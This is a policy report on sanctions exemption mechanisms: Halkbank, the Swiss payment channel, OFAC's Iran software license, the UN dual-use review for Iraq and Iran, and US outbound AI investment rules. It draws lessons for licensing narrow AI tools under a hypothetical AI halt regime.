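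A jury convicted Atilla in January 2018, and he served most of a 32-month sentence. Prosecutors charged Halkbank itself in October 2019. The bank pleaded not guilty and argued for years that state ownership made it immune from prosecution, until the Supreme Court let the case go ahead in October 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says* (2026).

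The trial never took place. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charges if Halkbank avoided transactions that benefit Iran and let an outside expert review its compliance. The bank paid nothing and admitted no crime. Banking Dive reported that prosecutors cited Turkey's help in negotiating the Gaza cease-fire and the release of hostages. At a hearing, the judge questioned the lack of any penalty, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (2026). He dismissed the indictment on June 17, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey’s Halkbank* (2026).

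This outcome probably did little to reassure ordinary banks. Halkbank escaped a fine partly because its government had something the US government wanted, and a private bank that handles a hospital's software subscription can't expect to have that leverage. Its compliance officers are more likely to remember the decade of litigation and Atilla's prison sentence.

The scheme involved no actual food, so a stricter definition of food would not have stopped it. Stopping it would have required someone outside the bank to confirm that a ship had sailed or a warehouse had received the goods. Sales of AI services would be easier to fake, since they involve no cargo and leave no customs record. A shell clinic could pay a frontier laboratory for "diagnostic software" and receive access to a prohibited model, or nothing at all, and the invoice would look the same. An inspector would need evidence of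 use, such as the number of scans processed, and confirmation from real doctors.

### The Swiss payment channel

The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Swiss companies could in principle still sell food and medicine to Iran, but very few banks would handle the payments, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. To solve this, the Swiss government negotiated the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement with Washington, which took effect on February 27, 2020. It was open to food, pharmaceutical and medical companies based in Switzerland, including foreign-owned ones.

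An exporter that used the channel had to investigate its Iranian business partners more thoroughly than usual, and so did its bank. They reported the results to the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, which verified them and passed them to the US Treasury, as the law firm MME (2020) explains. In return, the Treasury assured the bank that US law allowed it to process the payment. Bourse & Bazaar called this the first "letter of comfort" the Treasury had given a foreign bank for exempt trade with Iran. Two governments had therefore reviewed the details before the bank processed the payment, whereas under a general license the bank has to judge the transaction itself.

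The Swiss company Novartis sold cancer and transplant drugs worth 2.4 million Swiss francs in a pilot transaction in January 2020. The first regular transaction did not take place until that summer. The Swiss authorities told Swissinfo that the channel had processed six deals in total by March 2026. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, suspected that it had been dormant for several years.

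Six deals is a tiny share of the trade. Iran News' *Iran-Switzerland Trade Grows by 12%, Reaches $241m in 2024* puts Swiss exports of all kinds to Iran at about $221 million that year, based on the Iranian chamber of commerce's count. The Treasury had said from the start that companies could keep using existing exceptions outside the channel (*United States and Switzerland Finalize the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement*, 2020). If Vaez is right, nearly all of the 2024 trade must have gone outside the channel, so some exporters evidently did find a bank.

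A much larger sum also bypassed the channel. In 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian money for food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. The parties routed it through Switzerland's central bank rather than the commercial banks in the arrangement.

It is unclear how much the channel's design contributed to its small volume. The extra checks and the need to share contract details with Washington may have deterred exporters. Politics probably mattered too. Vaez suggests that Iran began to fear another freeze after Switzerland joined the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022.

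A similar channel for AI would give a hospital's bank the certainty that a general license does not, and officials could check that the software exists and that doctors use it. But a channel that reviewed each contract could not handle thousands of small subscriptions. If officials instead examined a particular scan-reading tool and its seller, any bank could rely on their assurance for every hospital that bought the tool, until the model or the seller's ownership changed.

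## The US license for internet software in Iran

The Swiss channel required a review of each contract, but for internet software OFAC published a general license that lists the functions a product may serve for people in Iran. Any US company whose product serves one of those functions and meets a few other conditions can supply it without applying for permission. Iran is under one of the broadest US trade bans, so this license is probably the closest existing model for allowing some software while prohibiting most other trade.

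### From free email to cloud services

In March 2010, OFAC first authorized software and services for personal communication over the internet, but only if they were free to the user, according to the history in OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024). General License D, issued in May 2013, added paid versions and a list of permitted hardware. General License D-1 replaced it in February 2014, clarified the wording, and allowed some hardware and software to be brought back from Iran.

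OFAC then left the text unchanged for more than eight years, until it issued General License D-2 on September 23, 2022. Two days earlier, the Iranian government had cut off internet access for most of the population during protests over the death of 22-year-old Mahsa Amini in the custody of the Morality Police. In May 2024 OFAC moved the license into its Iran regulations, as section 560.540.

### Permission by function

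D-1 gave six examples of permitted services, including chat and email, web browsing, and blogging. D-2 added eight more, including automated translation, e-learning platforms, video conferencing, online maps and user authentication. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2022) thought D-1 had probably covered many of these already and that naming them helped confirm it. The general test is whether a service is "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet". OFAC (2024) calls the examples "illustrative but not exhaustive", so an unlisted product can still qualify.

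To qualify, software also generally has to be classified under US export rules as either EAR99, the label for items that those rules cover but do not specifically list, or 5D992.c, a code for mass-market encryption software. The 2024 rule also allows published software that the export rules do not cover. Exporters have to classify their products anyway, so this requirement adds little work.

Automated translation already relied heavily on neural networks by 2022, so the license permits at least one kind of narrow AI. But it sets no condition on the underlying model, so a translation service that runs on a frontier model could qualify too. A halt regime that copied the list would have to add such a condition.

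Listing functions also leaves borderline cases. OFAC has said in published answers that office productivity suites can qualify but that payroll software generally does not. If a company sells several programs as a bundle, each program must qualify separately. Even "user authentication" needed a definition, which Baker McKenzie (2024) summarizes as services for logging in or verifying who a user is.

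The license also covers cloud services that support the listed functions or any other transaction the Iran regulations allow. For example, because a separate license allows sales of medical devices to Iran, an American cloud company could host software that supports such a sale. But it could not sell that hosting to a state-owned Iranian hospital, because the internet software license lets the Iranian government receive only free, publicly available services.

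Cloud companies often sell to businesses that serve the public. If a German firm uses an American cloud to offer a messaging app in Iran, the cloud company has to check that the firm is not blocked and that the app is of a permitted kind. It can rely on information it already has, as a bank handling an aid payment can, and OFAC generally does not expect it to investigate the final users. If the firm offered payroll software instead, the cloud company would have to consider whether hosting it was a prohibited export.

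The license mostly helps people who want to supply Iran. It does not authorize Americans to import Iranian software or host it in an app store, so it offers no model for letting a hospital buy an AI scan reader from a sanctioned state.

### Why OFAC dropped the word "personal"

Until 2022, the license covered only "personal" communications. A company could check that its product was a messaging app, but it could not easily tell whether an Iranian user's messages were personal or commercial. If the app used end-to-end encryption, the company could not read the messages.

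Gibson Dunn describes the term "personal" in D-1 as a gray area that raised many compliance questions, and says that exporters often did not make full use of the license. A Treasury official confirmed that industry had called the word "a sticking point". According to the U.S. Treasury (2022), D-2 removed the requirement to verify that communications are personal, in line with similar licenses in other sanctions programs.

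The change allowed some business use, which OFAC evidently accepted so that more companies would offer their products. The license still limits commercial use where a seller can detect it. It excludes web hosting for commercial entities located in Iran, and a hosting company can usually see what kind of website it hosts. Sellers also still may not supply a paid service if they know, or have reason to know, that it is meant for the Iranian government.

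For AI, this counts against conditions such as "for civilian research only". The seller of a downloadable model cannot check what a buyer does with it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can check more than a messaging company can, because it can usually see each request and could count the scans a hospital submits. But it could not tell from a chemistry question whether the person asking was a student. A seller can more easily meet conditions honestly when they concern what the product can do rather than what the user intends.

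### The cap on laptops and tablets

The license also covers hardware, from phones to home satellite equipment. Some of its limits depend on how a product is designed. For example, the Federal Register's *Publication of the List of Services, Software, and Hardware Incident to Communications* (2024) covers consumer routers only if they are designed for 50 or fewer simultaneous users. A software license could include a similar limit, since a seller can cap the number of simultaneous users and an inspector can check the cap.

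From June 17, 2024, OFAC excluded laptops, tablets and other personal computers with an "Adjusted Peak Performance" above 1 Weighted TeraFLOP (WT). The unit comes from US export rules and measures speed: 1 WT is a trillion weighted floating-point operations per second. (The compute thresholds in AI bills count the total operations used in training instead.) To find a computer's score, an exporter takes the peak rate at which each processor adds and multiplies 64-bit numbers, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results:

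APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …

R is the rate in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, a specialized design found in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for other processors. If a laptop's main processor performs 0.4 trillion operations per second and its graphics processor performs 1 trillion, the laptop's score is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.42 WT, which is under the cap.

OFAC said the cap addressed concerns that people could connect many increasingly powerful devices to create high-powered computers. The cap makes this harder but does not prevent it, because the list does not limit how many laptops a buyer may acquire. A 100 WT cluster would need at least 100 laptops at the cap, but only 25 at 4 WT each.

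The unit is also a poor measure of usefulness for AI. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but developers mostly train AI models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Consumer graphics processors can be dozens of times faster with these shorter numbers, so two laptops with the same score may differ greatly in how well they train a model. The separate US controls on advanced chips use other measures. OFAC did not present its cap as an AI rule, and the number would be poorly suited to a halt regime.

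OFAC also set no numerical limit on cloud computing. A person in Iran who cannot get a fast laptop under the license might still use a much faster remote server, provided the service supports a permitted activity. This condition depends on the user's purpose, like the one OFAC dropped in 2022, although a cloud company can at least see how much computing a customer uses.

### Chatbots and coding assistants

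OFAC's published answers on the license do not mention AI chatbots or coding assistants. There is a reasonable case that a chatbot qualifies, because the license's examples are not exhaustive and a chatbot can translate, tutor and draft email, which resemble permitted functions. The hardware and software list also includes mobile phone apps and "services necessary for the operation of such software". Read literally, this wording could cover both a chatbot's phone app and the model on the company's servers that generates its answers.

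However, the license is for the exchange of communications, which most naturally means people communicating with each other. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a factory's production schedule isn't exchanging messages with anyone. The literal reading of the phone-app entry also seems too broad, because it would seem to cover a payroll app as well. The rule on bundles is hard to apply to a chatbot, because removing the ability to write payroll code from a model that also translates is harder than removing one program from a package.

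The case that the general license covers coding assistants is weaker. OFAC says companies may seek a specific license to export "certain software development tools" to Iranians who want to build their own anti-surveillance or anti-censorship apps. Companies wouldn't need one if the general license already covered all programming tools. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, announced in January 2021 that, after about two years of effort, it had obtained a US license to offer its full service in Iran.

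OFAC would probably deny a company's license application today. Since September 10, 2026, it has applied a presumption of denial to Iran-related applications, except where the law requires otherwise or in cases such as a risk to life, according to its *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026). On the same day, OFAC announced that an individual would pay $1,427,230 to settle a case over consulting for a leading Iranian software company and related dealings.

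The main AI companies have mostly not offered their services in Iran. In late 2025, Iran was missing from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published lists of supported countries, and from Google's list for developers using its Gemini models. The companies may have had reasons other than doubt about whether the license covers chatbots, since OpenAI and Anthropic also left out mainland China, which is under no comparable US trade ban. One reason could be that it is hard to get paid, because the license lets US banks process payments but not debit or credit an Iranian account.

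OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists authorizations that the agency suspended in August and September, including those for academic exchanges and aircraft safety. The internet software license, section 560.540, is not among them. But several of the suspended licenses were also part of the regulations, so this license's move into the regulations in 2024 gives sellers little protection against a sudden change of policy.

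In August 2026 OFAC also made anyone operating in Iran's technology sector eligible for sanctions, wherever they are based. Mondaq's *US Government Announces New Iran Sanctions Measures* (2026) noted that OFAC had not yet defined that sector. A foreign company offering a chatbot in Iran would be unsure whether the license covers its product and whether it could be sanctioned. A halt regime could avoid the first problem by stating whether general-purpose assistants are exempt.

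### The exemption for informational materials

Congress has put some trade outside OFAC's authority. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over foreign property and trade in an emergency. Amendments in 1988 and 1994 removed the power to regulate or prohibit imports and exports of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs. The exemption has exceptions, including some materials that fall under export controls.

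OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. It has long held that the material must already exist in finished form at the time of the transaction, so the exemption covers buying a finished Iranian novel but not paid work to rewrite one. American publishers rely on a separate general license for such editing. Under OFAC's Iran regulations, the exemption has also not covered software that is under US export controls. National Law Review's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026) reports that OFAC revised an exemption in those regulations, effective September 30, but does not specify which one. In any case, a regulation cannot cancel an exemption in the statute.

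Courts have reached different results on software. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had supplied Iranian companies with planning software and related services, and accepted OFAC's distinction between finished materials and tailored work. In 2020, two federal district judges temporarily blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because the restrictions would probably have interfered with informational materials that users shared on it, so the rulings protected the videos more than the app itself.

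Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download and run the model. The exemption plausibly covers published weights, because they are a finished file, the law covers every format, and published software generally falls outside US export controls. The exemption also covers imports, so the hospital might be free to download a scan-reading model that a listed laboratory had published. The hospital would have a much weaker claim to the exemption if it paid the laboratory to adapt the model to the hospital's scanners or to run it on the laboratory's servers.

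The argument against the claim is that people use weights to run a machine rather than read them. A court might therefore decide that Congress meant to protect only things that inform a human audience. No court appears to have decided whether published weights are informational materials.

### *Van Loon* and code that nobody controls

The other limit concerns asset freezes. In August 2022 OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that North Korean hackers had used and that pools cryptocurrency deposits to make them hard to trace. It uses smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. Its developers had permanently given up the ability to change or remove some of these contracts. Six users sued, arguing that OFAC had no power to block those contracts.

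In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit agreed. The emergency powers law lets the president block property in which a foreign party has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own these programs because nobody could control them or exclude others from using them. The ruling covered only the unchangeable programs, and it binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

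Published weights resemble the Tornado Cash programs in that, once thousands of people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or stop anyone from running them. A court that followed *Van Loon* might therefore find that a freeze on the developer did not cover those copies. But developers often publish weights under a license that claims ownership and restricts use, and anyone with a copy can alter it. A court could easily treat either fact as decisive, and none appears to have ruled on the question.

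Even under a broad reading of *Van Loon*, officials in a halt regime could still freeze a listed laboratory's bank accounts and offices, along with payments for its services. The case was also about blocking property, so the court did not decide whether a trade ban could cover the same code.

Both limits come from the wording of one US statute, and Congress could pass another, as it did in 2024 with a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to US app stores and hosting. The Supreme Court upheld that law against a free-speech challenge in January 2025. A statute carrying out a halt treaty could explicitly cover published weights, though it might face a similar challenge and could do little about copies people had already downloaded.

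## UN review of dual-use goods for Iraq and Iran

OFAC can license internet software by function because a messaging app does much the same thing for everyone who installs it. Licensing by function works less well for industrial goods, because a machine tool that cuts car parts may also be able to cut parts for a uranium centrifuge. Goods like this, with both permitted civilian uses and prohibited ones, are called dual-use. The UN has twice run a system for letting a sanctioned country buy them, for Iraq from 1996 to 2003 and for Iran from 2016 to 2025. In both systems, officials reviewed purchases before the goods shipped, and the rules for which purchases needed review were very important.

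### Holds in the oil-for-food program

The Security Council banned most trade with Iraq in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The oil-for-food program let Iraq sell oil again, but buyers paid into a UN-controlled escrow account, and most of the money went to food, medicine and other civilian supplies. Iraq and the UN agreed on the program in May 1996, and oil exports under it began that December (Congressional Research Service, 2003). By mid-2002 the program had approved supply contracts worth about $35.6 billion, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, which administered it.

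Iraq chose its own suppliers. The UN office could approve some of their contracts itself under a fast-track procedure, but many went to the Council's Iraq sanctions committee, where any member could place a contract on hold with no time limit. During a hold, the supplier could not ship the goods and did not know whether the contract would eventually be approved.

The value of contracts on hold was about $2.3 billion in November 2000 and more than doubled over the next 15 months. By January 2002, Benon Sevan, the head of the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, had expressed "grave concern" about the surge in a letter to the committee's chairman. CASI, a British group that campaigned against the sanctions, quoted the letter. Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002) reported a record $5.3 billion on hold that February, nearly all of it at the request of the United States. The UN office's *Weekly Update*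 (2002) for early March gives $5.32 billion for the week before, which was probably at or near the peak. This was about a seventh of the value of all the contracts the program had approved since it began.

In that March update, the holds covered 2,093 contracts. About $4.6 billion of their value was for humanitarian supplies and the rest was for oil equipment. Almost half of the contracts on hold in late 2000 were for transport and telecommunications, and water, sanitation and farm equipment also had high rates of holds. In the first full week of March 2002, members released 47 contracts, many of them for buses and other vehicles, and placed holds on 37 more. One $80 million contract for two gas turbines at a power plant in Dibis had been on hold since December 2000.

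Members had some reason for suspicion, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and a truck that carries flour can also carry missile parts. But the procedure gave them little reason to lift a hold once they had placed it. A member that kept its hold avoided blame for a truck ending up with a missile unit, while the resulting shortages of buses and electricity affected Iraqis.

### The Goods Review List

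An attempt to reform the procedure failed in mid-2001, and the Council shelved even the uncontroversial parts. In November 2001 it unanimously approved a proposed Goods Review List of items that would still need the committee's approval (UN, 2001). Resolution 1409 put the list into effect in May 2002. That vote was also unanimous, although Syria registered formal reservations, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime* (2002).

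Under the new procedure, a contract went to the UN office for a 10-day technical evaluation and then to the UN's weapons experts, who looked for items on the list. If they found none, the office approved the contract. The committee reviewed only contracts with listed items. Weapons remained banned outright, so the list only sorted civilian and dual-use goods.

Before the reform, a single worried member could block an unfamiliar product, such as a new kind of pump, indefinitely. After the new procedure took effect on July 15, 2002, the product was allowed unless it matched an entry on a list that the Council had already agreed on. A member that still thought it dangerous had to persuade the others to change the list. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme reported that month that the new rules also required the UN to sort the contracts already on hold into two groups, one of them for contracts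 with dual-use items.

The Dibis turbines were among the goods that benefited. The supplier sent more technical information, the reviewers found no listed items, and the UN approved the contract in October 2002 after 22 months on hold, according to the office's *Weekly Update* (2002) for late October. The case suggests that missing technical information could hold up a project just as a real weapons risk could, though one contract isn't enough to tell how many other holds were unnecessary.

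The Council changed the list within about seven months of adopting it. In December 2002, Resolution 1454 adjusted the entries on biological, chemical and missile-related goods. Thirteen members voted for it, and Russia and Syria abstained (UN, 2002). The resolution also ordered two thorough reviews within roughly six months and regular reviews after that (UN Security Council, *S/RES/1454 (2002)*).

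In its report on 2002, the sanctions committee credited the list with easing humanitarian supply and strengthening control over dual-use goods (UN Security Council, 2003). The first claim is plausible, since most of the delay had come from the committee. The procedure had been in effect for only eight months when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, which left little time to test the second claim.

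### Kickbacks on permitted goods

Under both procedures, Iraq's government took illicit payments on goods that the UN had approved. The UN set up an independent inquiry, led by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, which published its final report in October 2005. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, the inquiry alleged that 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold humanitarian supplies had paid kickbacks totaling $1.55 billion.

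Most of these involved overcharging. For example, a company selling trucks worth $1 million could write the contract for $1.1 million, collect that sum from the UN's escrow account, and pay the extra $100,000 to the Iraqi government outside the account. Some of the payments were fees for "after-sales service". The government also imposed illicit surcharges on oil between September 2000 and September 2002, and 139 of the 248 companies that bought Iraqi oil paid them, for a total of $228.8 million.

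The two sums add up to the $1.8 billion reported in Swissinfo's *Final oil-for-food report published*. The inquiry said companies would not necessarily have known about the payments. It also said corruption would have been less pervasive if UN managers had been more disciplined. According to PBS, the program was worth about $64 billion and helped feed Iraqis. The known kickbacks and surcharges were less than 3 percent of its value, but $1.8 billion was still a large sum for a government under sanctions to receive outside UN control.

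The reviewers had some warning. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Management of the Oil-for-Food Programme* has chapters on early allegations of kickbacks and on high-priced contracts that the UN office reported to the sanctions committee. But the review procedures focused on what a product could do, and an inflated price does not change a truck's capabilities. Proof of delivery, which would have exposed Halkbank's fictitious food trade, would have revealed very little in Iraq, where the trucks generally arrived.

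Inflated prices would be harder to detect for AI services than for trucks. A reviewer can look up what a truck costs, but software contracts vary widely in price, and an extra copy costs the seller almost nothing. A hospital that wanted to finance a listed laboratory could pay $500,000 for a tool for reading medical scans that other hospitals get for $50,000. The rules could require permitted sellers to publish a price list and report any sale above the listed price.

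### How the Iran procurement channel worked

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Its parties were Iran, the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Iran could again import many nuclear and dual-use goods, but Resolution 2231 required the exporting state to get the Security Council's approval for most of them in advance. Diplomats called this procedure the procurement channel.

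Like Iraq's list, the channel covered goods that officials had described beforehand. It used two existing control lists from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls. Under the deal's fourth annex (*JCPOA Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS), a state also had to seek approval for any unlisted item that it judged could contribute to activities inconsistent with the deal. The same rules applied to related services, such as training, financing and brokering.

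The Procurement Working Group of the Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) sets out the steps:

1. A company applied to its own government, since companies could not approach the Security Council directly.
2. The government sent the Council a proposal that described the item, named the exporter and the importer, and stated how and where the buyer would use the item.
3. A working group of the deal's parties, including Iran, had 20 working days to review the proposal, or 30 if a member asked for more time.
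4. If a member objected, any two members could refer the proposal to the Joint Commission, the body that oversaw the deal. It then had 10 working days to approve the proposal by consensus.
5. The Council had five working days to act on the recommendation.

One party could still block a sale, because the Joint Commission also needed consensus. Unlike in the Iraq review, however, no one could block a sale just by failing to answer, because the working group recommended approval if 30 working days passed without an objection.

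A rule that treats silence as consent can lead to arguments over what counts as an objection. In August 2019 Russia proposed an export to Iran under a separate, missile-related part of Resolution 2231, which used a similar procedure. Three Council members asked for the proposal to be denied, and the Council's facilitator, the diplomat who oversaw the resolution, recorded it as disapproved. Nearly two years later Russia still maintained that the Council had approved it because nobody had made a "formal objection" by the deadline. *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (Byrne Nason, 2021) describes the dispute.

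Critics thought the channel's deadlines were too short. In *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (2016, later updated), Albright and Stricker reported from interviews with officials that each agency typically had one to five days to examine a proposal. This is very little time to find out whether a car-parts factory has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Albright and Stricker wanted the United States to refuse proposals by default unless the parties had no military links and someone would check on the goods in Iran.

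### End-use certificates and the right to check

Each proposal needed an end-use certificate, a signed statement of what the buyer would do with the goods. Iran's atomic energy organization signed for nuclear uses, and its Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade signed for civilian ones, so a false certificate implicated both the government and the importer. But Iran had earlier obtained nuclear materials through front companies, so the ministry's signature by itself was weak evidence of how the goods would be used.

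The exporting state also had to secure the right to verify how and where the buyer used the goods, and be able to exercise it. Iran agreed to allow these checks on dual-use goods. It also gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, access to the places where it used imported nuclear items. The Joint Commission could send experts to help an exporting state with a check.

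According to Albright and Stricker, no state had reported carrying out such a check by mid-2017. They doubted that many would, and objected that only the supplying country could check dual-use goods. Their doubts are reasonable, since a country that hopes to sell more machine tools has little reason to look for misuse of the ones it has already sold.

Checks of this kind work better for hardware, including AI chips, than for software. If an inspector finds that a machine tool is missing from a factory, that is evidence of diversion. But if a clinic in a sanctioned state copies a downloaded model for a laboratory, the clinic still has the original, so an inspector would find nothing missing. A check would be more informative if the clinic used the model on the seller's servers, where the seller can count the scans.

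The channel covered goods and payments together, unlike the UN's separate permissions for aid to North Korea. Successful exporters received an approval letter to show to national authorities, and the approval could extend to directly related payments, shipping and insurance. However, the letter did not oblige any bank to process the payment.

### Fifty-two proposals

Officials had expected a large number of requests, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*, but only 52 proposals from five states had arrived by June 2021. Byrne Nason reported that 37 had been approved, 5 had not, and the governments concerned had withdrawn the other 10. Proposals took an average of 50 calendar days. A UN Security Council (2018) report covers the procurement channel's busiest known period, the six months to June 2018, when the working group reviewed 13 proposals.

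*Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Frazier, 2024) reported the same totals in December 2024, and the UN (2025) recorded no new proposals in the first half of 2025. The working group still continued to meet, and had held 99 meetings by May 2025 (Joint Commission, 2025).

Albright and Stricker described the first 16 proposals to use the channel. About two-thirds came from Germany. The goods included machine tools, capacitors, carbon fiber and a pump. The stated buyers included six in the car industry, two in oil and gas, and one each in dentistry, pharmaceuticals and cement. Albright and Stricker pointed out that Iran and other states had used several of these industries as fronts, so an ordinary-sounding buyer was little reassurance.

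The channel probably discouraged more trade than its five refusals suggest. Kazakhstan considered selling Iran 950 tons of natural uranium, but dropped the idea before submitting a proposal because the major powers advised that it would fail. Some of the 10 withdrawals may have had similar causes. The working group kept the proposals confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether it refused the right ones.

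The Washington Institute offered several explanations for the low numbers. Banks were reluctant to deal with Iran at all, and even more reluctant to finance dual-use goods. Some exporters may not have known the channel existed. Iran had also spent decades building networks to evade sanctions and had apparently kept using them, which made foreign companies wary of legitimate deals. In addition, the exporting state had to seek approval. Iran stressed this when others complained, although it could have refused goods that lacked approval.

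Some trade bypassed the channel. The United Arab Emirates told the UN in April 2018 that it had seized four shipments of dual-use goods for Iran since May 2016, including capacitors, a titanium rod and pieces of tungsten. Low use of the channel therefore did not mean that Iran had little interest in such goods.

States had submitted 16 proposals by mid-June 2017 and 37 by June 2018, so use of the channel was growing, perhaps as more exporters learned of it. Only 15 more followed in the three years after the United States left the deal, and then the proposals stopped. The renewed US sanctions seem the most likely cause of the decline, because UN approval did not protect a company or its bank from American penalties. But Iran began to breach the deal's nuclear limits in 2019, which gave governments another reason not to propose sales.

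A halt regime could face the same problem in reverse. If its members licensed a scan reader but the United States separately sanctioned the seller, many banks would follow the US sanctions.

### The return of UN sanctions in September 2025

The Council had planned for the channel to last ten years, according to a UN presentation (2017), and it nearly did. The channel ended on September 27, 2025, after the three European governments had triggered the return of sanctions. The old UN resolutions on Iran took effect again that day "in the same manner as they applied before" Resolution 2231, according to a UN note quoted in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025). Russia and China reject the restoration, but they hold that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule three weeks later, so the channel would be closed in their view too.

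The restored sanctions have since lost their independent expert panel, which was supposed to investigate violations. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The panel already had no members because the two countries had rejected all eight candidates in April. By October 1, the United States was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

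For a company with a long contract, the sudden end of the permission matters as much as the dispute over it. A halt regime that might revoke its AI permissions quickly would need rules for software already in use. Otherwise, a hospital could lose updates to its scan-reading software because of a dispute unrelated to the hospital or the seller.

### Lists of what is allowed and lists of what is reviewed

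A list of allowed goods and a list of goods that need review can have the same effect on products that exist when officials write them, but not on later products. If officials list what is allowed, a new product is blocked until they add it, even if it is harmless. If they list what needs review, a new product goes through unless an existing entry describes it, even if it is dangerous.

In a field where products change monthly, a list of allowed products would be out of date almost at once. If a translation tool were approved in March and updated in April, buyers would have to keep using the old version, including any security flaws that the unapproved update fixed. Reviewing each new version would not help much at the speed of the Iran channel, where decisions took 50 days on average and a state might have to resubmit a proposal if the description of the item changed. The developer of a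 monthly product would have replaced it before the approval came through.

A list of what needs review works better for new versions of AI tools, because most updates to a modest tool would match no entry and need no decision. But it is hard to write entries that stay accurate. The properties that make carbon fiber or a machine tool useful for centrifuges change slowly, so an exporter can check a product against an entry written years earlier. A compute threshold for AI would go out of date much sooner.

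Supporters of a halt could fairly argue that a list of allowed products is worth the inconvenience, because a missed AI system might do more damage than a missed pump. That argument is strong for products that nobody can take back, such as downloadable models. It is weaker for a scan reader that runs on the seller's servers, since officials who discover a mistake can order the seller to switch it off. Iraq's list also did not have to cover everything, because the weapons ban stayed in force alongside it. A ban on frontier development could serve the same purpose in a halt regime.

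For hosted narrow tools, a list of what needs review seems better, provided its entries describe measurable properties of the system and the seller instead of naming products. The list would need a deadline for decisions and a catch-all for new dangers, like the one in the Iran channel. It would also need faster revisions than the Security Council's list for Iraq, which took seven months to revise, because an AI developer may release several models in that time. A technical body could add entries immediately, and member states could vote to overturn them.

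UN experts examined each contract with Iraq's suppliers to decide whether it contained anything on the list, so suppliers could not declare their own goods unlisted. A halt regime would need a similar review, because a seller could otherwise describe a frontier model as a scan reader. As with a payment channel on the Swiss model, the regime's experts would need to examine products rather than individual subscriptions.

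## The US rule on investment in Chinese AI

Since January 2, 2025, a US Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain AI systems. The rule relies partly on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is the kind of measurable property that a review list for AI would need. It bans investment in companies with the largest models, requires investors to report deals with a middle group, and does not cover the rest.

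A Treasury office separate from OFAC administers the rule, which carries out an executive order President Biden signed in August 2023. It binds US citizens and permanent residents, US companies and anyone in the United States. It mostly covers deals that give the investor a stake or some influence, such as shares in a private company, a joint venture or a loan with special rights. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024), other activities, such as technology licensing and procurement contracts, fall outside the rule unless someone uses them to evade it. An American hospital could therefore buy an AI tool for reading medical scans from a Chinese firm even if the rule bars Americans from investing in that firm.

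Treasury concentrated on investment because, as it argues in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), American investors often bring managerial help, contacts and prestige as well as money. A hospital that subscribes to an AI tool gives the developer mostly money, so the rule is a better guide to sorting AI developers than to deciding which purchases to permit.

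### Bans, notifications and deals outside the rule

The rule sorts AI investments into three tiers:

- **Banned:** The company develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is primarily biological sequences, such as those of proteins or DNA. The ban also applies if the company designs a system exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends it for such use.
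- **Notifiable:** The system is not in the banned tier but took more than 10²³ operations to train. This tier also includes systems designed for military, intelligence or surveillance use among other uses, and systems that the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (simulated attacks on computer systems) or the control of robots.
- **Outside the rule:** The company's AI systems meet none of these tests.

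A model falls under the ban if it meets any one of the tests, so the ban covers both a small model for aiming missiles and a very large model with only commercial uses.

An investor in the notifiable tier can complete a deal without permission and then has 30 days to file a form. A halt regime could use a similar tier for AI tools that seem harmless but need watching. Officials would learn about each sale soon after it happened, which they might not under a plain exemption, and the hospital would not have to wait for a decision.

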